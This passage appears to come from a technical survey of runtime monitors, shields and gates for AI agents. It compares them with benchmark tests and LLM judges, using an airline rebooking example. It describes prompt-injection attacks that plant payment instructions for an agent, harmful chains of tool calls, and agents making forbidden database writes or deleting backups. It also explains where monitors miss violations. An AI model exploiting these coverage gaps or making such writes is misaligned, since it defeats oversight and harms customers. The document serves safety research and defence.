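Suppose the limit is 20% and δ = 0.5. The shield allows each risky action because 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. The agent can therefore exceed the limit even though every decision passed the check. To prevent this, the shield would have to keep a record of the first risk and account for it when it checks the second.

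Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of a violation, there are environments in which no shield, even one with memory, can guarantee the limit and also leave every acceptable policy alone. Their proof uses an example with a limit of 50%, in which a fair coin sends the agent into a left or a right room, each with one safe action and one that certainly causes a violation. An agent that misbehaves in only one room meets the limit, but one that misbehaves in both does not. If the agent chooses the bad action in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right one, so it must either block some acceptable agents or let the unacceptable one through.

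A limit on a violation rate therefore suits a test suite better than a shield, because a test suite can sample both rooms over many runs, while a shield monitors only one room in one run.

In practice, Heck and colleagues start with a strict shield and allow further actions, taken from the agent's logs, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. In a simulated drone delivery task with a 20% limit, an agent that ignored safety had a 24% chance of a violation. A classical shield cut this to zero but allowed only 21% of the agent's actions. A variant of the δ-shield blocked nothing and left the risk at 24%. The shield built from logs lowered the risk to 20% and allowed 66% of actions.

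### Training, testing and deploying with or without the shield

Developers can switch the shield on or off separately for training, testing and service. If it is on for both testing and service, the test measures the system that people will use, but not how the agent would behave if the shield failed. If it is on for testing and off in service, testers may credit the agent with safety that came from the shield. If it is off for testing and on in service, the test measures a different system from the one people will use, and the result can be too high or too low.

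In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues measured these differences in a two-player version of the game *Snake*. They trained agents with and without a shield against collisions, then had each play 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes a similar comparison for a simulated drone that follows a figure-of-eight path within limits on its position, speed and tilt. A safety filter, the control engineers' counterpart of a post-posed shield, corrects the drone's commands. The drone scores up to 250 for how closely it follows the path.

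| Training | *Snake* wins, shield off | *Snake* wins, shield on | Drone score, filter off | Drone score, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without shield or filter | 870 | 913 | 222.1 | 200.2 |
| With it; no penalty (*Snake*) or a mild one (drone) | 698 | 906 | 31.2 | 214.1 |
| With it, and a strong penalty for blocked or corrected actions | 776 | 919 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

The first two *Snake* agents had 913 and 906 wins with the shield on, but were 172 wins apart without it. A developer who tested only with the shield would miss this difference and be badly surprised if they later removed the shield. The drone trained with a mild penalty lost most of its score when the filter was off.

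This happens because an agent learns from consequences, and the shield removes the consequences of unsafe actions. If the *Snake* agent never collides, it can't learn from rewards which moves cause collisions. Penalizing blocked moves helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty often falls on a move that could lead to a collision some time later, which makes the danger harder to learn. When the filter was off, a strong penalty preserved the drone's score, but every version of the drone still broke its limits.

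Adding a shield after training helped the *Snake* agent, because collisions lose games, but it lowered the drone's score. This was probably because the path was slightly larger than the permitted area, so the drone had earned some of its 222.1 points by flying outside that area. This is the same problem as crediting the airline agent with upgrade-then-cancel when the gate will block it.

How the developer removes the shield also matters. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained agents in six grid worlds for 5,000 episodes each. Some agents lost their shield suddenly after 1,000 episodes. For others, the shield applied with a gradually falling probability, so they began to experience penalties while it still caught most mistakes. The average numbers of violations after learning were:

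- 1,023 for agents that never had a shield
- 502 after sudden removal
- 5 after gradual removal
- 0 for agents that kept the shield.

Here the agents that lost their shield did better than those that never had one, unlike in *Snake*. One difference is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after losing the shield, while Könighofer and colleagues removed it only for the final games. Rewards were also rare in the grid worlds, so unshielded agents struggled to learn at all. Gradual removal seems promising if occasional violations are tolerable, but an agent without its shield is no longer guaranteed to meet the specification.

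Keeping the shield on throughout need not make the agent worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a safety filter can eventually perform as well as the best policy that respects the constraints. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend this to two-player games in which both players act safely. They argue that the filter leaves safe policies unchanged, so any gain a player could make by switching to another safe policy is also available during filtered training.

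Wu and colleagues trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game, using the same filter in training and at deployment. In simulation, the robots won more often than those trained by eight other safe-learning methods. But the theorem requires a perfect filter, which stops every unsafe action and changes no safe one, and the robots' learned filter only approximates this. Heck and colleagues' result shows that a perfect filter may not exist for a requirement that limits a probability.

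### Shields with incomplete information

Carr and colleagues also studied how much information a shield needs. Their agents could not observe the full state, so the shield tracked every state compatible with the observations so far and allowed an action only if it was safe in all of them. This did not require the probability of each outcome. For a rule about states to avoid, the shield's model can even include outcomes that never occur, as long as it includes all those that do.

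In the rebooking game, a modelling error can cause a miss or a false block. A miss occurs if the modeller forgets that the new flight can sell out after a cancellation, because Exposed then becomes a winning state and the shield allows "cancel". A false block occurs if the modeller adds a failure that never happens, in which an exchange loses both tickets. The shield then blocks "exchange", and the customer can never change flights.

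Engineers can also let the model improve with experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates continuously as the agent collects data. However, blocked actions produce no data, so the agent may have to explore outside the shield's limits to find out whether they are safe.

Updating a shield at the wrong time can break the guarantee. In the example with two rooms, a shield could safely start allowing the bad action in one room. But if it updates during a run, it may allow the bad action in the left room on runs that go left and in the right room on runs that go right. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but the agent violates the requirement on every run. Heck and colleagues avoid this by updating only between runs.

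### What office and coding agents lack

According to Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), shields rely on two assumptions that are harder to satisfy with tool-using language models. The environment must have a finite abstraction, and a program must be able to correctly decide predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the state. The rebooking game satisfies both assumptions because it has five states and the airline's database shows which one the customer is in.

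An office agent can write an email of any length to any address, and a coding agent can run almost any command on a machine full of files, so nobody can list all the resulting states. Könighofer and colleagues' shield computes only the states that the agent could reach soon, and in *Snake* it could compute 17 steps ahead in under a second. But it still needs a model that predicts what each action will do.

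Some office requirements remain manageable, such as a daily limit on payments to each recipient, which needs only a running total for each one, however many there are. Ray contrasts this with a rule against emailing personal information to people outside an approved list. A program can check the list, but deciding whether free text contains personal information takes judgement that is sometimes wrong.

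*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a database agent that has to free disk space. It finds a folder called `/backups/active/`, misunderstands "active" and deletes the contents, the database's only current restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it. To block it, a shield would need a predicate such as "the company still needs these files", which the file system does not record.

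He and Yu instead ask a panel of language models to vote on each proposed change. In tests on simulated infrastructure changes, a single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%, though these figures exclude ambiguous scenarios. A shield could use the panel's decision as a predicate, but one wrong decision could put an unsafe state inside the winning region, and the shield would then allow the agent to enter that state.

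## Which requirements can be enforced while an agent runs?

A gate could not enforce everything that a test suite can score, even if it could correctly answer every yes-or-no question about the agent's situation. It has to decide partway through a conversation, when the agent's later steps are unknown and some facts may be missing. Two older lines of research deal with this problem. Runtime verification researchers study what a program can conclude from an unfinished trace, and computer security researchers have worked out what a monitor can prevent.

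### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

In runtime verification, engineers write a property as a formula, often in a temporal logic like the one used for shields, and a program turns the formula into a monitor. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart compare this to a form of testing in which a program called an oracle acts as the monitor, observing the system and checking its output, although testers must also choose the inputs. A monitor can read a live trace or a recorded one, so an airline could use the same monitor in its tests and in service.

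However, a formula in this logic is true or false of an infinite trace, and a monitor has only the beginning of one, called a prefix. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts:

- true, if every possible continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula
- false, if no possible continuation satisfies it
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

Suppose the agent must not cancel a booking until the customer confirms. Before either event happens, the verdict is inconclusive. If the agent cancels first, the verdict is false. If the customer confirms first, it is true, and later events can't change it. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report the start of every conversation as a success or a failure before the outcome is decided.

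The monitor combines two automata, simple machines that move between states as they read the trace. One represents the formula and the other its negation. The verdict is inconclusive while both automata could still accept some continuation of the trace. It becomes false once the formula's automaton can accept none, and true once the negation's automaton can accept none. The monitor therefore reaches each verdict as early as the trace allows. In the worst case, its size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but for the real specifications that Bauer and colleagues tried, it had about as many states as the formula had symbols.

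For some formulas, no verdict ever comes. "Every request is eventually answered" becomes

G(request → F answer)

where F means "now or at some later step". However many requests the agent has ignored, it could still answer them all, and however many it has answered, it could ignore the next one. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation will ever lead to a verdict of true or false, and they call a property monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. By this definition, the rule about requests is not monitorable. Such properties are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a collection of software specifications, and 43 of the monitors could only ever report "inconclusive".

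Testers avoid this difficulty because the conversation is over, so an unanswered request will stay unanswered. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues against treating a live trace as if it ended at the latest step, because a monitor observes only the beginning of a longer behaviour. A test may therefore return "false" while a monitor returns "inconclusive" on the same messages. The two checks are still consistent, since the tester also knows that the agent has stopped.

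### Safety and liveness

Every trace that violates a safety property, such as the water tank's limits, begins with a bad prefix, which no continuation can repair. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any prefix. Many requirements are neither, but *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) cites a proof that any property combines one safety property and one liveness property.

The rule against cancelling an ineligible booking is a safety property. The bad prefix ends with the call to `cancel_reservation`, and rebooking the customer afterwards doesn't undo the violation. "Every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property, because an agent that hasn't answered yet could still do so later. It becomes a safety property if the airline adds a deadline, such as ten steps, because once ten steps pass without an answer, no later step can meet the deadline.

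The tests and the gate must then count steps the same way. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single tool call can make several facts true at once. If a monitor reads those facts one after another, it counts one step as several, and its deadlines shift unnoticed.

"The final database is correct" is harder to classify. An agent that misspells a passenger's name can correct it later, so the misspelling is not a bad prefix. Even if the airline prohibited temporary mistakes, the gate would not have the test suite's answer key.

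### What a monitor can achieve by stopping a program

Schneider (2000) asked in *Enforceable Security Policies* which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program when it is about to break one.

1. The monitor has information only about the current run. The policy must therefore be one that each run satisfies or breaks on its own.
2. The monitor cannot count on a later step to put things right, because the program might stop before then. If it has to reject a prefix, it has to reject every continuation as well.
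3. The monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Many practical rules are safety properties, such as access rules that depend on a program's earlier actions (Basin, 2012).

The first condition excludes some security policies. Whether a program leaks a secret, for example, depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different, which the current run doesn't show. The same condition excludes many evaluation results. An agent's success rate, its pass^k score and whether it treats two customers with identical bookings alike all depend on more than one run.

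Schneider also shows that a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties, because time keeps passing after it halts a program. If the airline promises an answer within 60 seconds, halting the agent after 59 seconds only ensures that the airline breaks its promise. A limit of ten steps is technically enforceable, because a halted agent takes no more steps, although the customer still gets no answer. But the monitor cannot enforce even this limit if it must report the problem to the program and let it continue, as the airline's gate does when it returns an error message, because the agent keeps taking steps. A gate that can replace actions can do better by using the last permitted step to hand the customer to a human.

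Monitors can detect more than they can prevent. Suppose the airline requires that the agent either only reads records for the whole conversation, or only reads records and holds seats until it hands the case to a human. Bauer and colleagues use a formula of this form to show that some monitorable properties are neither safety properties nor their duals, whose satisfaction always shows after finitely many steps. A monitor is useful here because it can report that the requirement is met when the agent hands over the case, or broken if a payment comes first. But an agent that keeps holding seats forever without handing over the case also breaks the requirement, and there is no step at which stopping it is clearly justified.

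A designer can sometimes avoid these limits by enforcing a stricter safety property that implies the original requirement. The price is false blocks.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can do more than halt a program. Some can suppress an action and let the program continue, some can insert actions, and edit automata can do both. Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the behaviour of runs that already obey the policy.

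An edit automaton can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the program tries to pay, the automaton holds the payment back. If the program later issues the confirmation, the automaton releases both actions in order. If the confirmation never comes, the payment never happens, so the rule isn't broken. A stopping monitor cannot enforce this rule, because a payment with no confirmation yet isn't a bad prefix.

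In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti and colleagues extended this analysis to programs that may run forever. They proved that, with some technical exceptions, edit automata can enforce a class they call infinite renewal properties. This class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

This technique is difficult to use with LLM agents because tool calls return results. Ligatti and colleagues note that interactive programs often need an action to return a value before they can continue. In those cases, they note, a monitor has to let each permitted action run before it checks the next. An agent that books a flight may need the reservation number for its next call, but a gate can't supply that number while it is holding back the booking. An email is easier to hold back because the agent usually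 doesn't need a result from it.

### Ray's theorem for irreversible tool calls

Ray considers a gate that must decide on each action before it takes effect, when the action cannot be undone. The gate has correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions and some memory, such as running totals. Ray's Theorem 1 states that this gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if

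- the policy is a safety property, and
- the gate can determine, for any trace so far, whether it already contains a violation.

The theorem applies to any policy that permits at least one trace. One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. Before each action, the gate checks whether the action would result in a trace that contains a violation, and blocks it if so. No violation takes effect, and the gate never interferes with a compliant agent.

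Conversely, a transparent gate cannot enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Some trace violates such a policy without having a bad prefix, so the actions up to any point in that trace also begin some compliant trace. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of the violating trace one at a time. Because a transparent gate must let compliant traces through unchanged, it has to allow each action in turn, and so it lets through the whole violating trace. Ray shows that this holds even if the gate decides at random or substitutes other actions.

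Ray's example is again a payment that must be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes the payment, the gate has to allow it, because the agent may be about to confirm. If the confirmation never comes, the gate can't undo the payment. An edit automaton can enforce the rule only because its model assumes the automaton can delay the payment.

An airline can therefore change what is enforceable by changing its tools. If the payment provider can reserve money before collecting it, the gate can block the collection until the confirmation is sent. The airline could also replace the two tools with one that pays and sends the confirmation together. If it can do neither, it could adopt a rule like one of Schneider's, under which the only thing a seller may do after taking a payment is deliver the service. That rule is a safety property, but it doesn't stop the seller from taking the money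 and then doing nothing.

The theorem concerns enforcing a rule, which can be easier than analysing it in advance. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether a given rule would ever block anything if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can always determine this for a more restricted language, in which counters only go up. That language can still express spending caps and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access.

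Theorem 1 also assumes that the gate's answers are correct and does not account for how the agent reacts to a block. Ray analyses both issues separately.

### When two cases look the same to the gate

A requirement can be a safety property and still be unenforceable because the gate lacks information needed to check it. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) addresses this by giving monitors additional verdicts, including one for cases where no continuation of the trace could show the monitor whether the property holds.

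For example, suppose two customers have identical economy bookings, both insured and more than a day old. Under the airline's insurance rule, the customer who is ill can cancel, but the one who has changed plans cannot. A gate that reads only the proposed call and the database, like the one Zhang and colleagues built, receives the same information in both cases.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on what any gate can achieve in such a situation. Take an action that is permitted in one case and forbidden in another. The limit involves three quantities:

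- α, the risk, is the chance that the gate admits a forbidden action in the second case.
- β, the lost usefulness, is the chance that it rejects the permitted action in the first case.
- δ, the distinguishability, measures how much the gate's information differs between the two cases, from 0 if it is identical to 1 if it never overlaps.

Their Theorem 2 states that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

The proof uses the fact that the gate's decision depends only on its information, so its chance of admitting the action can differ between the two cases by at most δ. Since the gate admits the action with probability at least 1 − β in the permitted case, it admits it with probability at least 1 − β − δ in the forbidden case, which is therefore a lower bound on the risk α.

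For the two insured customers, δ = 0. If the airline wants the gate to admit 95% of cancellations by customers who are ill, then β = 0.05 and α is at least 0.95, so the gate must also admit at least 95% of the forbidden cancellations. If the airline instead wants to stop 95% of the forbidden cancellations, the gate must reject at least 95% of the legitimate ones. A better rule or model cannot improve on this without more information.

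Suppose the gate can also check for a doctor's note, which 70% of the ill customers and 10% of the others provide. Now δ = 0.6. If the gate requires a note, it rejects 30% of the legitimate cancellations and admits 10% of the forbidden ones, which is exactly the limit, since 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1. But to admit 95% of the legitimate cancellations, it would also have to accept five out of six customers without a note, and would then admit 85% of the forbidden ones. The theorem's minimum for this figure is only 35%, so the actual risk can be much higher than the minimum.

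Asking more questions helps only if the two customers would answer differently. If the healthy customer is willing to claim to be ill, δ may stay at 0 even when the gate reads the whole conversation. A tester can still classify the healthy customer's cancellation as forbidden because the tester invented the customer and knows the real reason, which neither the gate nor the agent could find out.

Wan and colleagues describe three ways to operate safely without resolving the ambiguity. For the airline, these might work as follows:

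- It could make the forbidden case impossible by design, for example by unlocking the cancellation tool only after the insurer has approved the claim.
- It could limit the agent to actions that are acceptable in both cases, such as opening a claim.
- It could block the cancellation and use the fallback, such as a human who can investigate.

A company may also decide to accept some risk, which their three options leave out.

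### Which test criteria can move to runtime

The following table applies these results to the airline's tests.

| Criterion | Can a gate enforce it? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Never cancel a booking that the records show to be ineligible | Yes, unchanged | The database |
| Never cancel before looking up the booking | Yes, unchanged | The trace so far |
| Answer every request | After reformulation | A step limit, with a handover as the last permitted step |
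| Confirm every payment | After reformulation | A delayed payment, or one tool for both actions |
| Cancel only if the insurance covers the reason | After reformulation | The insurer's approval in the database |
| Answer within 60 seconds | No, but a monitor can report a breach | A clock |
| Leave the database as the answer key requires | No | An answer key for a live customer |
| Succeed in 95% of conversations | No | Results from many runs |

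The first two criteria can move unchanged from the tests to the gate because they are safety properties and the gate can read the same relevant facts as the tests. If the gate reads less than the tests, even these criteria need reformulating. For example, a gate that reads the database but not the trace cannot check whether the agent looked up the booking.

Reformulating a requirement can change what it achieves. Kekatos and colleagues built a gate for a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. All the gate's rules concern the past or the current state, so no later event can overturn a verdict. They tested it in two military settings, with nine attacks and nine harmless traces in each. Without the gate, every attack succeeded. With all its rules active and its stricter blocking policy, no attack succeeded and the gate refused no harmless traces. But Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge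 that the gate cannot express a rule such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility".

Their policy also requires the agent to evacuate urgent casualties within an hour. The gate's version permits a launch for an urgent casualty only if the casualty was reported within the past hour. Taken literally, this rule blocks late evacuations but does nothing to make the agent evacuate anyone on time. Measuring how many casualties reached hospital in time would expose the difference, but testing with the gate's own rule would not.

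Part of the answer-key criterion can also be enforced at runtime. A gate that reads the conversation could compare each call with the list of actions the customer approved. This would catch an agent that got approval for one flight and then booked another, but not one that misunderstood the request and listed the wrong flight, if the customer said yes without noticing the mistake.

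## Do evaluations and runtime monitors catch the same failures?

When agents serve live customers, there is no answer key, so many companies rely on an LLM judge's verdicts instead. Im used τ²-bench's airline and retail simulations to test whether those verdicts can replace an answer key, and also measured whether gates prevented the failures the judge missed.

### Four scores for every episode

Im ran two agents, one using GPT-4.1 and one using the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of four gate settings, which makes 90 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 2,160 episodes. Four methods then scored every episode:

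- Benchmark scoring compares the final database and the required actions with the answer key.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls, but has neither the key nor the airline's or retailer's policy.
- The same judge scores the episode again with the policy document in its prompt.
- A short program, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, compares two facts: whether the task called for a write to the database, and whether a write took place. The episode passes if both answers are yes or both are no.

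When the judge scored the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with benchmark scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that benchmark scoring failed, and it failed only 17 episodes that benchmark scoring passed. Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote would not help, because it keeps making the same errors.

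These counts imply a pass rate of 53% under benchmark scoring and 96% under the judge. A company that tested its agent with benchmark scoring and then monitored it with this judge after release would mistake the change in scoring method for a large improvement in the agent.

The answer key can be wrong as well. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who asked for the total cost of their remaining flights. The agent correctly added $402 and $306, but the scorer failed it because the key required the reply to contain "1628". According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the developers of the next version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. They also gave two tasks opposite answers under the same policy clause, permitting a workaround in only one of them.

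Im therefore needed a reference that didn't depend on any of the four methods. Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without access to the scores or the key. For each episode, they judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change the data or leave it alone. They disagreed on at least one of these questions in 62 episodes and settled the differences in a meeting.

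Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 episodes. On whether the agent had handled the request correctly, benchmark scoring matched the human labels in 82% of episodes, the boundary evaluator in 77% and the judge in 58%. On policy compliance, all four methods did slightly worse than a rule that calls every episode compliant, which is right 69% of the time. The two annotators also found this question the hardest, agreeing on 65% of episodes at first and 74% after they narrowed it to whether the final state complied. A dashboard that reports "policy compliance" from any of these methods is therefore of little use, at least on these tasks.

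### Eleven forbidden writes

In 11 of the 120 labelled episodes, the agent changed the database when it should have left it alone. In the main experiment, which shortened long transcripts, the judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im then gave the full transcripts to the same judge and to two stronger models. The right-hand column covers the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct.

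| Method | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | 0 | 9 |

These failures are easy to overlook partly because nothing in the transcript looks like an error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that the benchmark's write tools do not enforce the policy. The transcript of a forbidden cancellation therefore contains a successful tool result and often a satisfied customer. To mark the episode as a failure, a judge has to work out which rule applies and look up the facts earlier in the conversation.

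The policy document made almost no difference to the two weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it failed 40 of the 55 correct episodes. A gate with those error rates would block every forbidden write, but it would also block most of the airline's legitimate business. All three judges are OpenAI models, and newer ones may do better. A developer who changes the judge's model or prompt should expect its errors to change too.

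Im's definition of a forbidden write guaranteed the boundary evaluator's perfect score. An episode counted as a forbidden write if the annotators judged the agent's decision to be wrong and a write took place that the answer key did not expect. The boundary evaluator fails every episode with an unexpected write, so it could not have missed any of the 11.

A fairer comparison uses all 53 episodes in which the annotators judged the decision about changing data wrong. Benchmark scoring marked 40 of them as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy marked 34, and the boundary evaluator marked 24. In 25 of the 29 episodes the boundary evaluator missed, the task called for a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

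### Why the rule cannot simply become a gate

The boundary evaluator needs no language model and caught what the judges missed, but it would be hard to use as a runtime check in front of the database. The first of the two facts it relies on, whether the task called for a write, comes from the answer key. The evaluator doesn't need the correct final database, but someone must have decided in advance how the customer's request should end.

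Im suggests that a company could specify, for each type of request, whether a write should follow. This works for baggage questions, which should never change a reservation, but not for cancellations, because some customers are entitled to one and others, like the holder of OBUT9V, are not. If the airline labels cancellation requests "write expected", the check passes every forbidden cancellation, and if it labels them "no write expected", the check fails every legitimate one. To label each request correctly, the airline would have to apply its cancellation rule to the booking, which is what the gate was supposed to do.

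The boundary evaluator is more useful before release. Im proposes rerunning the test tasks with each new version of the agent and having people review only the episodes whose label changed. For live traffic, the evaluator is limited to requests with the same right answer for everyone.

### Gates that read a shortened record

In the setting without a gate, the agents made an unexpected write in 60 of 540 episodes. The rate was 19.3% for the airline, whose tasks often tempt the agent to break a rule, and 0.8% for the retailer. In the other three settings, GPT-4.1 mini checked each write against the policy before it ran. These settings ranged from only recording an objection to blocking the write if two new attempts also failed the check.

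Im compared the gate's strictest setting with no gate and found no statistically significant improvement. For the airline agent using GPT-4.1, nine forbidden writes occurred only without the gate and nine others only with it. For GPT-4.1 mini, 11 occurred only without the gate and four only with it, which is hopeful but could be chance. At the retailer, the gate seemed to do harm, though this could also be chance. With GPT-4.1, 17 episodes that passed the boundary evaluator without the gate failed with it, while four changed the other way.

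A likely reason, based on the traces, is that the gate read only a digest of the conversation. The digest contained the last 20 messages, cut to 800 characters each. If it still exceeded 6,000 characters, it included only the last eight messages. Retail tool results averaged 976 characters, and 59% exceeded the 800-character limit, compared with 28% of airline tool results.

The LLM judge passed two episodes in which the gate rejected a customer's legitimate requests. In the first, a retail customer asked to modify an order. The order's status was "pending", but the digest left that word out because it came at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result. The gate rejected the change five times, mostly because nothing confirmed that the order was pending, and the system then blocked it. In the second, the customer had proved their identity early in the conversation, but those messages had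 dropped out of the digest. The gate rejected the customer's cancellation and return requests three times, the last two for lack of authentication, and the agent gave up.

Missing evidence explains these false blocks better than the misses, since a gate that cannot confirm a precondition should block more often. The misses may also stem partly from the strictest setting, which ended in a block and a handover in only 15 of its 540 episodes, and from the gate's model, GPT-4.1 mini, which passed nearly every forbidden write when it served as the judge. Im did not repeat the experiment with a repaired digest, so the digest's contribution to the result is unknown.

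The gate that Zhang and colleagues put in front of the same airline's tools reads the database directly, so it never loses a booking's status because a message was too long. The gate blocked none of the 49 writes in the benchmark's reference solutions when the researchers replayed them.

### Violations behind a correct result

Benchmark scoring caught the forbidden writes that the judge missed. But it does not detect when an agent skips a required step and the database still ends up correct. According to Im's summary of *Near-miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), 8–17% of the calls that changed data in τ²-bench's airline domain were hidden policy violations, even though the final state was correct.

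An agent that cancels a business-class ticket without checking whether any of the flights have been flown may happen to be right once, but it will also cancel the next customer's ticket, even though that customer's outbound flight left yesterday. Im's annotators would probably have passed the first episode too, since they judged compliance by the final state.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) repeats the measurement with other agents. It takes the episodes that passed benchmark scoring and counts the successful writes for which the agent had skipped at least one lookup the policy requires.

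| System | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Agent with the PolicyGuard gate | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| Agent with PolicyGuide | 15.6% | 34.7% |

PolicyGuard, the gate that Kang and colleagues built, did not make these near misses rarer. PolicyGuide did reduce them, by steering the agent through the whole workflow instead of checking one action at a time. The percentages depend heavily on which lookups count as necessary. In *PolicyGuide*, automatically generated rules determine this, so the difference between 25.4% and 8–17% may not reflect a difference between agents.

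A runtime monitor can easily detect when an agent skips a lookup. Developers can also run that monitor over the test traces so that cancellations made without the lookup don't get full marks.

### Four ways to miss a violation

Monitor coverage is the share of relevant requirements, action routes and violations that a monitor can observe and judge. A single percentage would not tell a developer what to repair, so it helps to examine coverage along four lines:

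- **Requirements.** The monitor needs a rule for what went wrong. Im's boundary evaluator has no rule about what a write should contain, so it passes an agent that books the wrong flight.
- **Action routes.** Every action that could break the rule has to pass the monitor. If the airline's gate checks `cancel_reservation` but the agent can also edit the database through a general-purpose tool, the gate covers only one route to a cancellation.
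- **Information in the trace.** The monitor needs the facts that the rule refers to, such as the order status that Im's gate never received.
- **Time left to intervene.** The verdict has to arrive while someone can still prevent the harm. A judge that reads finished conversations is always too late for that, however accurate it is.

A gap in any one of these areas is enough to let a violation through, and different gaps need different fixes. For example, a better model won't help if an action bypasses the monitor, and speeding up the model won't supply a fact the monitor is missing.

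Some facts are missing from the agent's own context as well. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines policy-invisible violations as actions that look normal and have the user's approval but break company policy because of a fact the agent has no record of, such as who a document's recipient is or what the document is for. A monitor that reads only the agent's trace will miss these violations because the trace lacks the same facts. To catch them, it needs a separate connection to the company's records.

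### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues measured how much a formal monitor can check using existing traces. They replayed recorded runs from public benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing program that checks traces against temporal formulas. These formulas can also refer to particular people or objects and to elapsed time. No agent ran during the experiment, so the results cannot show how an agent would react if the monitor blocked an action.

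Two collections of attacks supplied most of the data. In AgentDojo, someone plants an instruction in material that the agent reads, such as an email that tells it to pay the attacker. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in harm. The researchers wrote five general rules, each of which requires an approval before a certain kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The rule for deletions is

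G(delete(x) → once approved(x))

where "once" means "now or at some earlier step".

The monitor flagged the harmful last step in 71.8% of the STAC chains. On GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs, it flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 benign runs. The researchers consider that false-positive rate far too high for a gate and suggest using the rules to select runs for human review.

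The false alarms arise mainly because the traces contain no user approvals. Every AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, which sets the task, so the user never has a chance to approve a later action. The condition "once approved" is therefore always false, and the rule about payments flags every payment. A list of suspicious words in tool names would give the same verdicts.

The effect is clearest in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where both customers and attackers want the agent to send money. The monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs in those tasks. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments or messages, it flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

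STAC's users send more than one message, but a search of those messages found permission before the harmful step in only three of the 483 chains. The researchers then searched 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, whose policies require the agent to ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before a write. The rules would therefore have something to check in the airline's traces. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so the search could not measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

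AgentDojo and STAC record the order of events but not when they happened, so a monitor cannot check rules about elapsed time on their traces. To show what such rules could do, the researchers wrote some timed logs by hand. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after the user consented and flagged the same export at 48 hours. The airline's 24-hour cancellation window is also a rule about elapsed time, so a monitor cannot apply it to a trace without timestamps.

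The monitor missed attacks largely because its rules didn't cover them. In STAC, 136 chains ended in an action outside all five rules, such as editing a spam filter or a calendar. The researchers also tested the monitor on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, compared with 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harms such as bad advice or leaked private information, which are in the text, while the sequence of tool calls looks ordinary.

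### Using the history that is there

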